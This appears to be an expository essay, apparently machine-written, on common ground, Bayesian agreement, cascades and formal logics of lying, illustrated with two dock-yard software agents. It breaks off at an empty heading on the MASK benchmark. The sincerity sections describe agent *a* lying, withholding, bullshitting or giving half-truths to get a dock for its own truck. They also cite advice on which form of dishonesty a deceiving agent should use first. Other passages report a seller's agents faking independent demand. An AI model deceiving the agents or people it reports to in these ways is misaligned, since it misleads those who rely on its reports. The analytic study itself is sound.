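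Stalnaker's later work raises a problem about how belief and acceptance are related. A police officer stops a driver for speeding, and the driver asks whether they can settle the matter right now. Both understand this as a bribe offer, but on Stalnaker's view it may not be common ground, because one of them may be unwilling to acknowledge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this self-contradictory, since Stalnaker counts belief as a form of acceptance, so whatever the two mutually believe they would also mutually accept. He could avoid the contradiction by allowing that people sometimes believe something but decline to treat it as true in the conversation, which seems right about the driver and the officer. But then acceptance would no longer be strictly weaker than belief, because each could occur without the other.

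### Where common ground comes from

Nobody checks all the levels in Stalnaker's definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calculates that the first four levels alone would involve 30 propositions for two people and over 11,000 for ten. Clark therefore follows Lewis in looking for a shared basis, such as a loudspeaker announcement, from which people can infer the levels.

Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Two paediatricians who discover each other's profession can take much of medicine for granted. Other common ground is personal and comes from experiences such as seeing something together or having talked about it before. In the yard, *a* and *b* can take the safety manual for granted because both work there. They can take the fog for granted if each knows that the other's cameras show it. They can also take this morning's late delivery for granted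 because *a* reported it and *b* replied.

Talk is a less dependable basis for common ground than Stalnaker's account suggests, because people mishear and misunderstand. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) say that a speaker who utters a sentence has only presented it. It becomes part of the common ground once the hearer accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They call this process grounding and take its two phases, presentation and acceptance, from Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse*. "Accept" means something different here than it does for Stalnaker. When *b* shows that it has understood *a*'s report, it has accepted the message in Clark's sense, but it may still doubt that the dock is free.

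A hearer may fail to notice that the speaker said anything, notice but not catch the words, or catch the words but not understand them. Speakers look for positive evidence that they were understood. The hearer can nod or say "uh huh", keep paying attention, or respond in a way that makes sense only if they understood.

If every "okay" needed another "okay", grounding would go on forever, like the automatic acknowledgements on the yard's radio. It stops because some evidence doesn't need separate confirmation. When *b* answers a question, for instance, the answer continues the conversation and also shows that *b* understood the question. People also aim only for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Like the threshold in common *p*-belief, this criterion rises with the stakes, although Clark and Brennan don't put a number on it. In calls to British directory enquiries,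 where one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time.

### A misunderstanding about dock 3

Suppose the yard renumbered its docks on Monday and *b* still has the old map. Agent *a* reports that dock 3 is free, meaning the dock by the cold store. On *b*'s map, dock 3 is the one by the fuel pumps. Stalnaker calls such a context defective, because the parties presuppose different things.

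If *b* replies "okay", *a* will think that *b* has understood, and the truck will go to the fuel pumps. The same will happen if *b* repeats "dock 3", because this shows only that *b* received the words. It would be better for *b* to describe the dock differently by asking whether *a* means the one by the fuel pumps. Then *a* can explain that dock 3 has been the one by the cold store since Monday. Agent *b* confirms that truck 12 is on its way to the cold store, and *a* soon sees it turn that way. From then on, both can take the new numbering for granted.

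Clark and Brennan note that people repeat words back when the exact wording matters, and offer another description when it matters which object the speaker means. People choose whatever takes the least combined effort, which depends on the medium. For example, an "okay" takes more effort in a typed exchange than in a spoken one because it is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. Software agents can usually send an extra message with very little effort, so they could confirm a dock by both its number and its location even when people wouldn't bother.

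### A simulation with 500 agents

Grounding happens between a few agents at a time, but a whole yard may need to use the same names for its docks. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, simulated how common ground spreads through a network of 500 agents. The agents choose between several alternatives, which could be slang terms or rival names for one dock. For each name, an agent has a level of certainty *x* between −1 (sure that other agents don't know it) and +1 (sure that they do). Each interaction has four steps:

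1. A randomly chosen agent sends a name to one of its neighbours. It picks each name with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta x}$, so it favours the names it thinks others know.
2. The receiver accepts the name with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, where *x* is its own certainty. The researchers set $\beta$ to 5, so a receiver with a certainty of 0 accepts half the time, and one with a certainty of 0.5 accepts about 92% of the time.
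3. The receiver's response fails to reach the sender with probability $\varepsilon$. The sender then interprets the silence as $\gamma$, a number between −1 (rejection) and +1 (acceptance).
4. The sender's certainty about the name moves a fifth of the way towards +1, −1 or $\gamma$. If the receiver accepted, its certainty moves a fifth of the way towards +1. If it rejected, its certainty about that name stays the same. Either way, it becomes slightly less certain of all the other names.

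Ye and colleagues varied the number of names (2, 4, 8 or 16), the share of lost responses (10% to 50%) and the meaning of silence, and ran each combination 100 times. They then looked for clusters of agents with similar certainties.

In the setup representing face-to-face talk, 10% of responses went missing and senders treated silence as rejection. With up to eight names, the agents typically ended up in a single cluster, and with 16 they formed two on average. In the setup representing online talk, half the responses went missing and senders treated silence as neutral. Clusters took longer to settle, and their average number rose from two with two names to 12 with 16 names. When senders treated silence as acceptance, two or four names still produced separate clusters. With eight or 16 names, common ground could collapse, leaving over 30% of agents outside any cluster.

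The simulation most reliably produced a single cluster when half the responses were lost and senders treated every silence as rejection. Senders then gave up on names quickly, including some that the receiver had accepted, until hardly any were left. The researchers suggest that online platforms could encourage people to treat silence as rejection. This may be good advice for choosing between dock names, since any name will do if everyone uses it, and the simulation treats all the alternatives as equally good. It would be risky for reports about whether a dock is free, because agents could discard a true report when replies were lost. The "online" and "face-to-face" settings are also the researchers' assumptions, not measurements of real conversations.

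### Do language models use what they share?

Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested this with a version of the board game *Dixit*. Four players hold picture cards. One, the storyteller, secretly chooses a card and gives a clue to it. The others each add a card of their own and then guess which one is the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess correctly, so it helps to know something that only one other player knows.

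In 100 games without special shared information, most clues were too obvious. For example, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department" for a picture of a many-headed dragon.

| Storyteller | Everyone guessed | Some guessed | Nobody guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.3% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.3% | 37.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.8% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 72.4% | 24.1% | 3.5% |
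| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 74.4% | 22.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 24.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.6% | 22.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers then gave two copies of a model the same ten short stories and told each copy which other player had them. The other two players, both Gemini-2.5-Flash, didn't have the stories. This cut the share of obvious clues by 30% to 50% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for instance, hinted at a picture of a turkey by alluding to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner. But many clues still revealed the card to players who hadn't read the stories.

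In another experiment, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories and played against Gemini-2.5-Flash, which did not have them. In some games, the prompt told the first two models that they shared the stories. In others, it said only that the stories were obscure and that other players might not know them. The models could remember the previous three rounds.

| Model | Did the prompt say the stories were shared? | Clues referring to a story | Reasoning showed awareness of sharing | Average points as storyteller |
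|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 96.2% | 96.2% | 5.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.7% | 90.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20.3% | 10.2% | 1.2 |

Without the information, GPT-5 mostly stopped referring to the stories, which was at first a sensible response to the warning. Gemini-2.5-Pro kept referring to them and did slightly better, but its reasoning rarely showed that it had worked out why this was useful. The two models shared the stories, but the stories weren't common ground in Stalnaker's sense, because neither model seemed to have a view about what the other took for granted.

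Both models could have learned more about what other players knew as the game went on. If one player alludes to a story and another guesses the card, each has some reason to think that the other knows the story. Ahuja and colleagues found little sign that either model drew this conclusion. They relate this to Lewis's distinction between having a reason to believe something and believing it. The awareness figures are rough, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and GPT-5 provides only a summary of its reasoning. But GPT-5's drop from 4.8 points to 1.2 doesn't depend on those figures.

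In a second game, the sender had to give a clue that helped its teammate guess a hidden number on a scale more accurately than the opposing team. Teammates were copies of the same model and had the same stories, but senders succeeded only 29% to 37% of the time, depending on the model. They seemed to misjudge how the teammate would interpret the clue more often than they failed to find a connection with the stories.

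The researchers didn't test people for comparison, and newer models may do better. Neither game let players ask what a clue meant, so the results cover what models infer about shared information but not how well they repair misunderstandings. For the yard, the results suggest telling *a* and *b* outright which maps and logs they share, instead of relying on them to work it out.

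## Whether honest exchange leads to agreement

Two agents that share a map can still disagree about dock 3, because they have watched it at different times and from different sides. If each honestly tells the other how likely it thinks the dock is to be free, we might expect their estimates to move closer together. Under some conditions the estimates have to become equal. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved this for two agents who meet three conditions:

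- They have a common prior. Before either learned anything, they gave every possible state of the world the same probability.
- They are Bayesian. Each one's current probability for an event, its posterior, is the prior probability conditional on exactly what it has learned.
- Their posteriors for the event are common knowledge.

The agents may have learned quite different things, and neither needs to know what the other saw.

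The proof uses the chains of states from Aumann's test for common knowledge. Start at the true state and collect every state that lies on a chain of states that *a* or *b* can't tell apart. Call this set *R*. Because *a*'s posterior for the event *A* is common knowledge, *a* has the same posterior $q_a$ everywhere in *R*. Now *R* consists of whole groups of states that *a* can't tell apart, and in each group *A* takes up a share $q_a$ of the probability. It must therefore take up the same share of *R* as a whole. But *R* also consists of whole groups of *b*'s, so

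$$q_a = P(A \mid R) = q_b.$$

If every class in a school has an average mark of 70, the school's average is 70. If the school then regroups its pupils and the new classes all have the same average, that average must also be 70.

Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states and an event that occurs in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. Agent *a* can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so its posterior is 1/2 either way. Agent *b* can tell only whether the state is 4, so in state 1 its posterior is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, but *b* can't rule out state 3, where *a* would not know whether *b*'s posterior was 1/3 or 1.

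### Nine states and four announcements

Agents that lack common knowledge of their posteriors can reach it by talking. In *Rational Dialogues*, the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate their 1982 proof that two Bayesians with a common prior and finitely many possible states who take turns announcing their posteriors reach agreement after finitely many announcements.

Their standard example can be applied to the yard. Suppose the morning could go in nine equally likely ways, called states 1 to 9, and dock 3 will be free at noon only in states 3 and 4. Agent *a* can tell from its sensors whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Agent *b* can tell from the gate log whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Both agents know all this, but neither knows that the true state is 1.

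| Announcement | States it rules out | What the speaker would have said there | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1–6 |
| *b*: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 1–4 |
| *a*: 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 1–3 |
| *b*: 1/3 | none | – | 1–3 |

Agent *a* starts at 1/3 because the dock is free in one of the three states it considers possible. Agent *b* starts at 1/2 because the dock is free in two of its four. Had the state been 4, *a* would have started with states 4, 5 and 6, and *b*'s answer of 1/2 would have left it with only state 4, making it certain that the dock would be free. Since *a* repeats 1/3 instead, *b* rules out state 4 and moves to 1/3.

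Both agents knew from the start that the state wasn't 5 or higher, so they learned nothing new about the dock from the first two announcements. But the announcements, like the father's remark to the muddy children, changed what one agent could infer from the other's next answer. A listener would probably think that *a* was just being stubborn.

A listener can tell very little from a transcript. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between perfect Bayesians, as long as everyone immediately agrees with any speaker who announces 0 or 1. They construct a conversation in which each agent says 1/4 twice and then jumps to 3/4. So two agents who have given the same number several times may still change it.

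### The cost of agreeing

"Finitely many" could mean a conversation longer than anyone's life. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that it doesn't if approximate agreement will do. Suppose the agents want their estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, as judged by their common prior. They need at most

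$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To get within a quarter of each other three times out of four, 64 messages are enough, no matter how much each agent knows.

The proof uses the average, over all states, of the square of the latest estimate. When *b* replies to *a*, this average rises by the average squared gap between their two estimates. As long as the estimates remain more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $\delta$, the average rises by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$ per message. It can't go above 1, so this much disagreement can last for only a limited number of messages.

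Agents don't have to send exact numbers. Aaronson gets a bound of the same order when they say only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" relative to what an outsider with the same prior would estimate from the conversation so far. The constant in that proof is 3,072, which he didn't try to reduce, so the bound of 64 messages becomes about 200,000.

The bound covers agreement at some point in the conversation, but the agents may disagree again afterwards. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives cases in which lasting agreement takes a number of steps proportional to *k*, the number of different observations each agent might have made. With a thousand possible observations, *a* could instead have used ten bits to tell *b* which one it made.

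Aran Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the analysis to *N* agents, both people and AI systems, who have to agree on *M* objectives and may start from different priors. He proves that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, however much computing power they have. He also gives a procedure in which they first construct a common prior and then converge, using at most on the order of

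$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where *D* is the largest number of possible states for any objective. Going from two agents to twenty multiplies the lower bound by 100 and the last term of the upper bound by ten million.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should seek agreement on a short list. The advice may be good, but his general lower bound only weakly supports it. Ignoring the constant, twenty agents with 100 objectives and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would need about 270,000 bits, less than an ordinary photograph takes up. The number of bits becomes exponential only if the list of objectives is exponentially long. He gets a stronger bound, which also grows with *D*, for procedures that first build a common prior in a particular way.

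### Do the premises hold?

The common prior has attracted the most criticism. Economists who assume it often follow John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. But he thought systematic errors of reasoning might also explain their disagreement. The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that the ordinary requirements of rationality allow people to have different priors.

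Aaronson takes the opposing argument from Tyler Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?*. It concerns what made the priors differ. If it was schooling, then the two people had the same prior before school, and their apparent difference in priors is a difference in experience. Pushed far enough back, the argument ends with genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that they would have lacked with different genes. The argument gives people a reason to doubt their own priors, but it doesn't supply a common one to use instead. The question is easier for software. Two copies of a dispatching program can share a prior because a developer gave it to them, while programs from two companies probably won't share one.

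Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) shows that the proof assumes more than a shared prior. The agents also need common knowledge of which prior they share and that each of them updates on it correctly. If either is missing, they can have common knowledge that their posteriors differ.

In one of Aumann's examples, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees one toss. Someone who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and someone who saw tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But if one of them might have suspected from the start that the coin favored tails, the other can no longer infer from "1/3" that they saw tails. Three heads in four tosses also give 2/3, so a hearer who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw can't tell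 how much weight to give that number.

Perfect Bayesians also do an unrealistic amount of calculation. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate them well enough that a referee couldn't tell the difference, but the time this takes is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and he calls the procedure impractical. Nayebi's version for two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances has a bound of around $10^{10^{13}}$ steps. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so limited agents may still be able to agree with less computation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that they can if they meet a weaker standard than being Bayesian. Each party has to be calibrated during the conversation, which roughly means that things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and the parties don't need a common prior.

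The theorem's third condition implicitly assumes sincerity. Aumann notes that announcing posteriors makes them common knowledge if the agents trust each other. Suppose the true state in the nine-state example had been 4. After *b* says 1/2, *a* knows that dock 3 will be free. If *a* wants the dock for itself, it can repeat 1/3. Agent *b* then wrongly rules out state 4 and also says 1/3. The transcript is the same as before, and the two agents appear to agree.

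Ordinary disagreements fail at least one of the conditions, and Aaronson describes a sign of this. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. If both are honest Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, but hardly anyone enters an argument expecting the other person's new estimate to match their own on average.

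### When agreement is evidence

Even perfect agents can agree without having learned all they could from each other. On the forum LessWrong, a review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private. Each thinks there is a one in six chance that their numbers match. Their estimates are common knowledge, so they agree and have nothing to revise. But if Alice told Bob that she rolled a six, he would know whether their numbers matched.

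Such cases are rare, in that slightly loading the dice would usually make each agent's estimate reveal its roll. But they show that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition under which agents who reach agreement are also accurate and stay close to agreement afterwards. Roughly, each agent's information must be less useful to someone who already has the other's. The dice are the opposite case, because each roll is useless without the other.

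When several agents report the same thing, the value of their agreement depends on where they got it. Suppose *b* thinks it equally likely that dock 3 is free or occupied, and that each monitor reports the dock's status correctly 80% of the time. One report of "free" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives a probability of 80%. If three monitors with independent errors all report "free", the odds are

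$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 98.5%. If one monitor looked and the other two copied it, the odds are still 4 to 1 and the probability is still 80%. If *b* had no idea which of these arrangements was in place and thought them equally likely, it should end up at about 86%.

Agents can repeat each other without intending to copy. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, and separately Abhijit Banerjee, described how this happens when people decide in turn and see only what earlier people chose. Suppose several monitors, each 80% accurate, take turns glancing at a dock and publicly announcing "free" or "occupied". If the evidence is tied, a monitor goes by its own glance. If the first two say "free", a third that saw a truck has two reports against one, so it should also say "free". Its announcement gives the fourth no evidence about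 the dock, because the third would have said "free" whatever it saw. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later monitor, so no announcement after the second adds any information.

Economists call this an information cascade. With these numbers, the monitors end up in a wrong one about 6% of the time, however long the line is. Each monitor reasons correctly, but the group can still go wrong because the monitors announce only their conclusions. If they published what they had seen, later monitors could count the glances, and a conclusion based on a hundred glances would almost never be wrong.

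Someone can also fake independent agreement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an online auction in which a seller's agents bid and comment to make an item look popular. A buyer who takes them for separate people concludes that the item must be valuable. An agent can also mislead itself by accident, when it stores an early mistake in memory and later retrieves it as if it were confirmation. Li and colleagues want systems to record the evidence for every change of belief. Such a record would expose the agent's reuse of its own mistake more readily than the seller's deception, because the seller can also fake the sources.

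In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield had groups of language models debate questions. Accuracy sometimes fell as the debate went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading another model's faulty reasoning. This is worse than a cascade, in which agents at least weigh the earlier reports correctly.

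Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The populations settled on a shared name, and they favoured some names even when individual agents had no initial preference. A committed minority could then move everyone to a different name. These effects do no harm when agents are choosing a name for a dock, but they would if the agents were reporting whether the dock was free.

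Models can make the same errors even when they are kept apart. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If three models all report from the same camera image that dock 3 is free, *b* would probably learn more from a second camera than from a fourth model.

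## Sincerity and the ways a speaker can fall short of it

A second camera won't help *b* if the agent reading it wants dock 3 for itself. FIPA's standard language for software agents requires senders to be sincere, but rival firms that negotiate through such agents can't count on each other to comply. To describe an insincere speaker, a logic has to represent what the speaker believes, what it says and what it wants the hearer to believe. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) presents such a logic.

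### A logic of belief, intention and communication

Sakama and colleagues add two operators to the logic of belief. $I_a\,p$ means that *a* intends *p*, and $\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p$ means that *a* communicates *p* to *b*. Both work the way belief does. For example, $\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p$ holds if *p* is true in every world that fits what *a* has told *b*. The logic makes three assumptions about agents:

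- Their beliefs are consistent, and so are their intentions and what they tell any one hearer.
- They are right about their own beliefs. An agent that believes *p* believes that it does, and an agent that doesn't believe *p* believes that it doesn't.
- They are also right about their own intentions and messages.

Agent *a* communicates *p* sincerely if it says *p* and believes it:

$$\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a\,p$$

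It is intentionally sincere if it also intends *b* to believe *p*:

$$\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a\,p \wedge I_a B_b\,p$$

The extra condition excludes the double bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with an old joke about a traveller who says he is going to Pinsk. He is going there, but his distrustful companion suspects he said so in order to be disbelieved. If the companion is right, the traveller believed what he said but didn't intend to be believed.

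### "Dock 3 is free, and I don't believe it"

Let *p* be "dock 3 is free". No agent *a* can sincerely say $p \wedge \neg B_a\,p$ ("dock 3 is free, but I don't believe it is"), although it may well be true. Philosophers name such sentences after G. E. Moore.

1. Since *a* is sincere, it believes the whole sentence, and so it believes both parts: $B_a\,p$ and $B_a \neg B_a\,p$.
2. Since *a* is right about its own beliefs, $B_a\,p$ gives $B_a B_a\,p$.
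3. So *a* believes that it believes *p*, and also believes that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that its beliefs are consistent.

Agent *a* can't sincerely say "dock 3 is free, and I don't believe it", because sincerely saying that the dock is free requires believing it. Agent *b* can sincerely say "dock 3 is free, and *a* doesn't believe it", because *b* can believe the dock is free even if *a* doesn't. An agent that passes on information it distrusts should therefore name the source. For example, it can sincerely say "the schedule lists dock 3 as free, but I don't believe it".

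### Lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths

Sakama and colleagues define four kinds of dishonesty. The first three have short formulas:

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | $\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a \neg p \wedge I_a B_b\,p$ | *a* thinks dock 3 is occupied but reports it free, so that *b*'s truck gets stuck in the queue. |
| Bullshit | $\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a\,p \wedge \neg B_a \neg p$ | *a*'s camera is down, but its report form needs an entry, so it puts "free". |
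| Withholding | $\neg \mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a\,p \wedge I_a \neg B_b\,p$ | *a* sees that dock 3 is free and keeps quiet so that its own truck gets there first. |

In a half-truth, *a* says something it believes in order to make *b* believe something else that *a* thinks is false. Suppose the truck at dock 3 has left (*p*), and *a* wants *b* to conclude that the dock is free (*q*), although another truck has already backed in. The definition is

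$$\begin{aligned}&\mathit{Say}_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a\,p \wedge I_a B_b\,p\\ &\wedge\; B_a \neg q \wedge \neg \mathit{Say}_{ab} \neg q\\ &\wedge\; B_a B_b (p \rightarrow q) \wedge \neg B_a B_b\,q \wedge I_a B_b\,q.\end{aligned}$$

Even intentional sincerity doesn't guarantee honesty. On the first line, *a* is intentionally sincere about the truck's departure. On the second, it believes the dock isn't free but doesn't say so. On the third, it thinks *b* will infer from the departure that the dock is free, doesn't think *b* already believes this, and wants *b* to believe it.

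When *a* says *p* and intends *b* to believe it, *a* is either sincere (it believes *p*), lying (it believes the opposite) or bullshitting (it believes neither). Withholding can accompany a lie. If *a* says the dock is free while believing it is occupied, it also withholds its belief that the dock is occupied. Two statements that are each bullshit can together be a lie. Suppose *a* knows that either dock 3 or dock 4 is occupied but not which. If it tells *b* that dock 3 is free and then that dock 4 is free, it has no view on either statement, but it believes they can't both be true.

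Different incentives produce different kinds of dishonesty. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada compares two financial advisers. One earns a commission on the products that clients buy, and so has a reason to lie about them or mislead clients with selected truths. The other charges by the hour and doesn't care what clients buy, but has to seem knowledgeable, and so has a reason to bullshit, which takes less effort than research. Paying a yard's monitors for each report would likewise encourage bullshit, and paying them for each truck sent to a particular dock would encourage them to lie or mislead.

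Lying depends only on the speaker *a*, but deceiving *b* also depends on *b*. If *b*'s camera shows a truck at dock 3, *a* can lie to *b* about the dock without deceiving *b*. Sakama and colleagues write deception by lying as $\mathit{Lie}_{ab}(p) \Rightarrow B_b\,p$, where the double arrow means that *a*'s lie brings about *b*'s belief. They define deception by bullshit, withholding and half-truth in the same way.

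They also recommend that a dishonest agent use the first of these that will achieve its aim: a half-truth, withholding information, bullshit, or a lie. If agents followed this rule, *b* could catch an agent in a half-truth and still trust it not to lie. But the ranking is based on how far the speaker departs from its own beliefs, so it is a poor guide to the harm to *b*, whose truck gets stuck at dock 3 either way. Half-truths may also be harder to catch, because each statement passes a check against the gate log.

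### Cases that test the definitions

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is at his cousins' house, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris turns out to be there, and they arrest him. Ibbieta lied, because he believed that his statement was false and wanted the guards to believe it. Sakama and colleagues describe deceiving as causing a false belief, but their formula requires only that the lie make the hearer believe *p*, so it implies that Ibbieta also deceived the guards about where Gris was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he didn't, which seems right. Adding $\neg p$ to the formula would fix this.

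Misleading truths are easier to classify. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Her answer fits the definition of a half-truth, though some philosophers call it a lie because she intends to deceive John. This matters if the yard has a rule that penalises lying, because under the narrower definition of lying, which excludes misleading truths, *a* could repeatedly mislead *b* without breaking the rule.

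A speaker may also say something false without expecting the hearer to believe it. Suppose a crime boss suspects that one of his henchmen is a police informant and tells him there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues cover such cases with a second kind of lie, whose definition replaces $I_a B_b\,p$ with $I_a B_b B_a\,p$. In the yard, *a* might report that dock 3 is free when *b* can see a truck in it, to make *b* think *a*'s camera is faulty.

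Neither definition covers a bald-faced lie. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who has openly bragged about cheating denies it to the dean, who will punish him only if he confesses. The student's guilt is common knowledge, so he can't intend the dean to believe the denial, or even to think that the student believes it. Some philosophers conclude that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Others deny that the student really lies. In *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, Krstic (2021) discusses a variant in which the speaker's blushing reveals the lie. Krstic designed cases of this kind to avoid objections to the ones based on common knowledge, but now finds them more problematic than they first seemed.

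Caminada defines lying more simply, as saying something that one knows to be false. This covers the student but not Ibbieta, because nobody can know that a true statement is false. Replacing "knows" with "believes" would cover both, but it would also count jokes as lies. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) compares several formal definitions with five conditions taken from philosophers. Heidenreich rejects Caminada's definition because it leaves out the hearer and the intention to deceive, and he finds that a 2010 definition by Sakama and colleagues meets all five conditions. This shows that their definition fits the traditional account of lying, but not that the traditional account is right about the student.

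The definition of bullshit is the least convincing. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who introduced the notion, meant indifference to the truth, whereas the formula describes ignorance of it. Suppose *a* has a blurred picture and thinks dock 3 is 60% likely to be free. If 60% is too low to count as belief, then saying "free" without qualification counts as bullshit, even if *a* tried hard to get it right. But an agent that knows the answer and would have said "free" whatever it was doesn't count as bullshitting. The logic has no degrees of belief, though if *a* can send probabilities, it can report 60%.

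### What the idealisations cost

Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that they keep the standard logic's assumption of logical omniscience, which means that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. This makes some ordinary lies impossible to describe. Whether a complicated timetable contradicts itself is a question of logic, but *b* might need hours to check it, and *a* could easily lie about the answer in the meantime. This lie is impossible in the logic because every agent already believes all logical truths.

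The same idealisation applies to speech, so an agent that says *p* also communicates everything that follows from *p*. If *a* lies that dock 3 is free, *a* also communicates that either dock 3 is free or the gate is open. If *a* believes that the gate is open, this second message is sincere. A program that rated agents by their share of sincere messages would therefore have to count only what they explicitly said.

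Caminada points out that half-truths exploit people's habit of jumping to conclusions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will probably infer that Tweety can fly, and will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary logic, omitting the fact that Tweety is a penguin would only mean that the hearer draws fewer conclusions. Sakama and colleagues handle this by having *a* assume that *b* already accepts the misleading rule, such as "if the truck has left, the dock is free". Their logic doesn't explain why *b* would rely on such a rule.

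### Do language models have beliefs?

The designer of a simple dock monitor can define its beliefs as the entries in its database. A language model has no such database, and its answer to a question may change with the wording. If the model has no beliefs, it can neither be sincere nor lie.

On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this view into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and offers of bets.

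They then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, representing the model's degree of belief. For a decision such as whether to vote against a player, they assumed that

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \log \frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0,$$

so a model that is more confident that the player is the werewolf should be more likely to vote against them. For the most capable models, a *z* inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Simply asking one of the best models for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often demanded a higher probability before acting when the same decision came as a bet.

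This supports talking about belief in capable models, at least for one-off questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Predictability may be enough for *b*, because it lets *b* use *a*'s answers to one question to anticipate *a*'s behaviour on another.

It is less clear whose belief *z* is. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. So two copies of the same model could read the same gate log and sincerely disagree about dock 3.

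### The MASK benchmark

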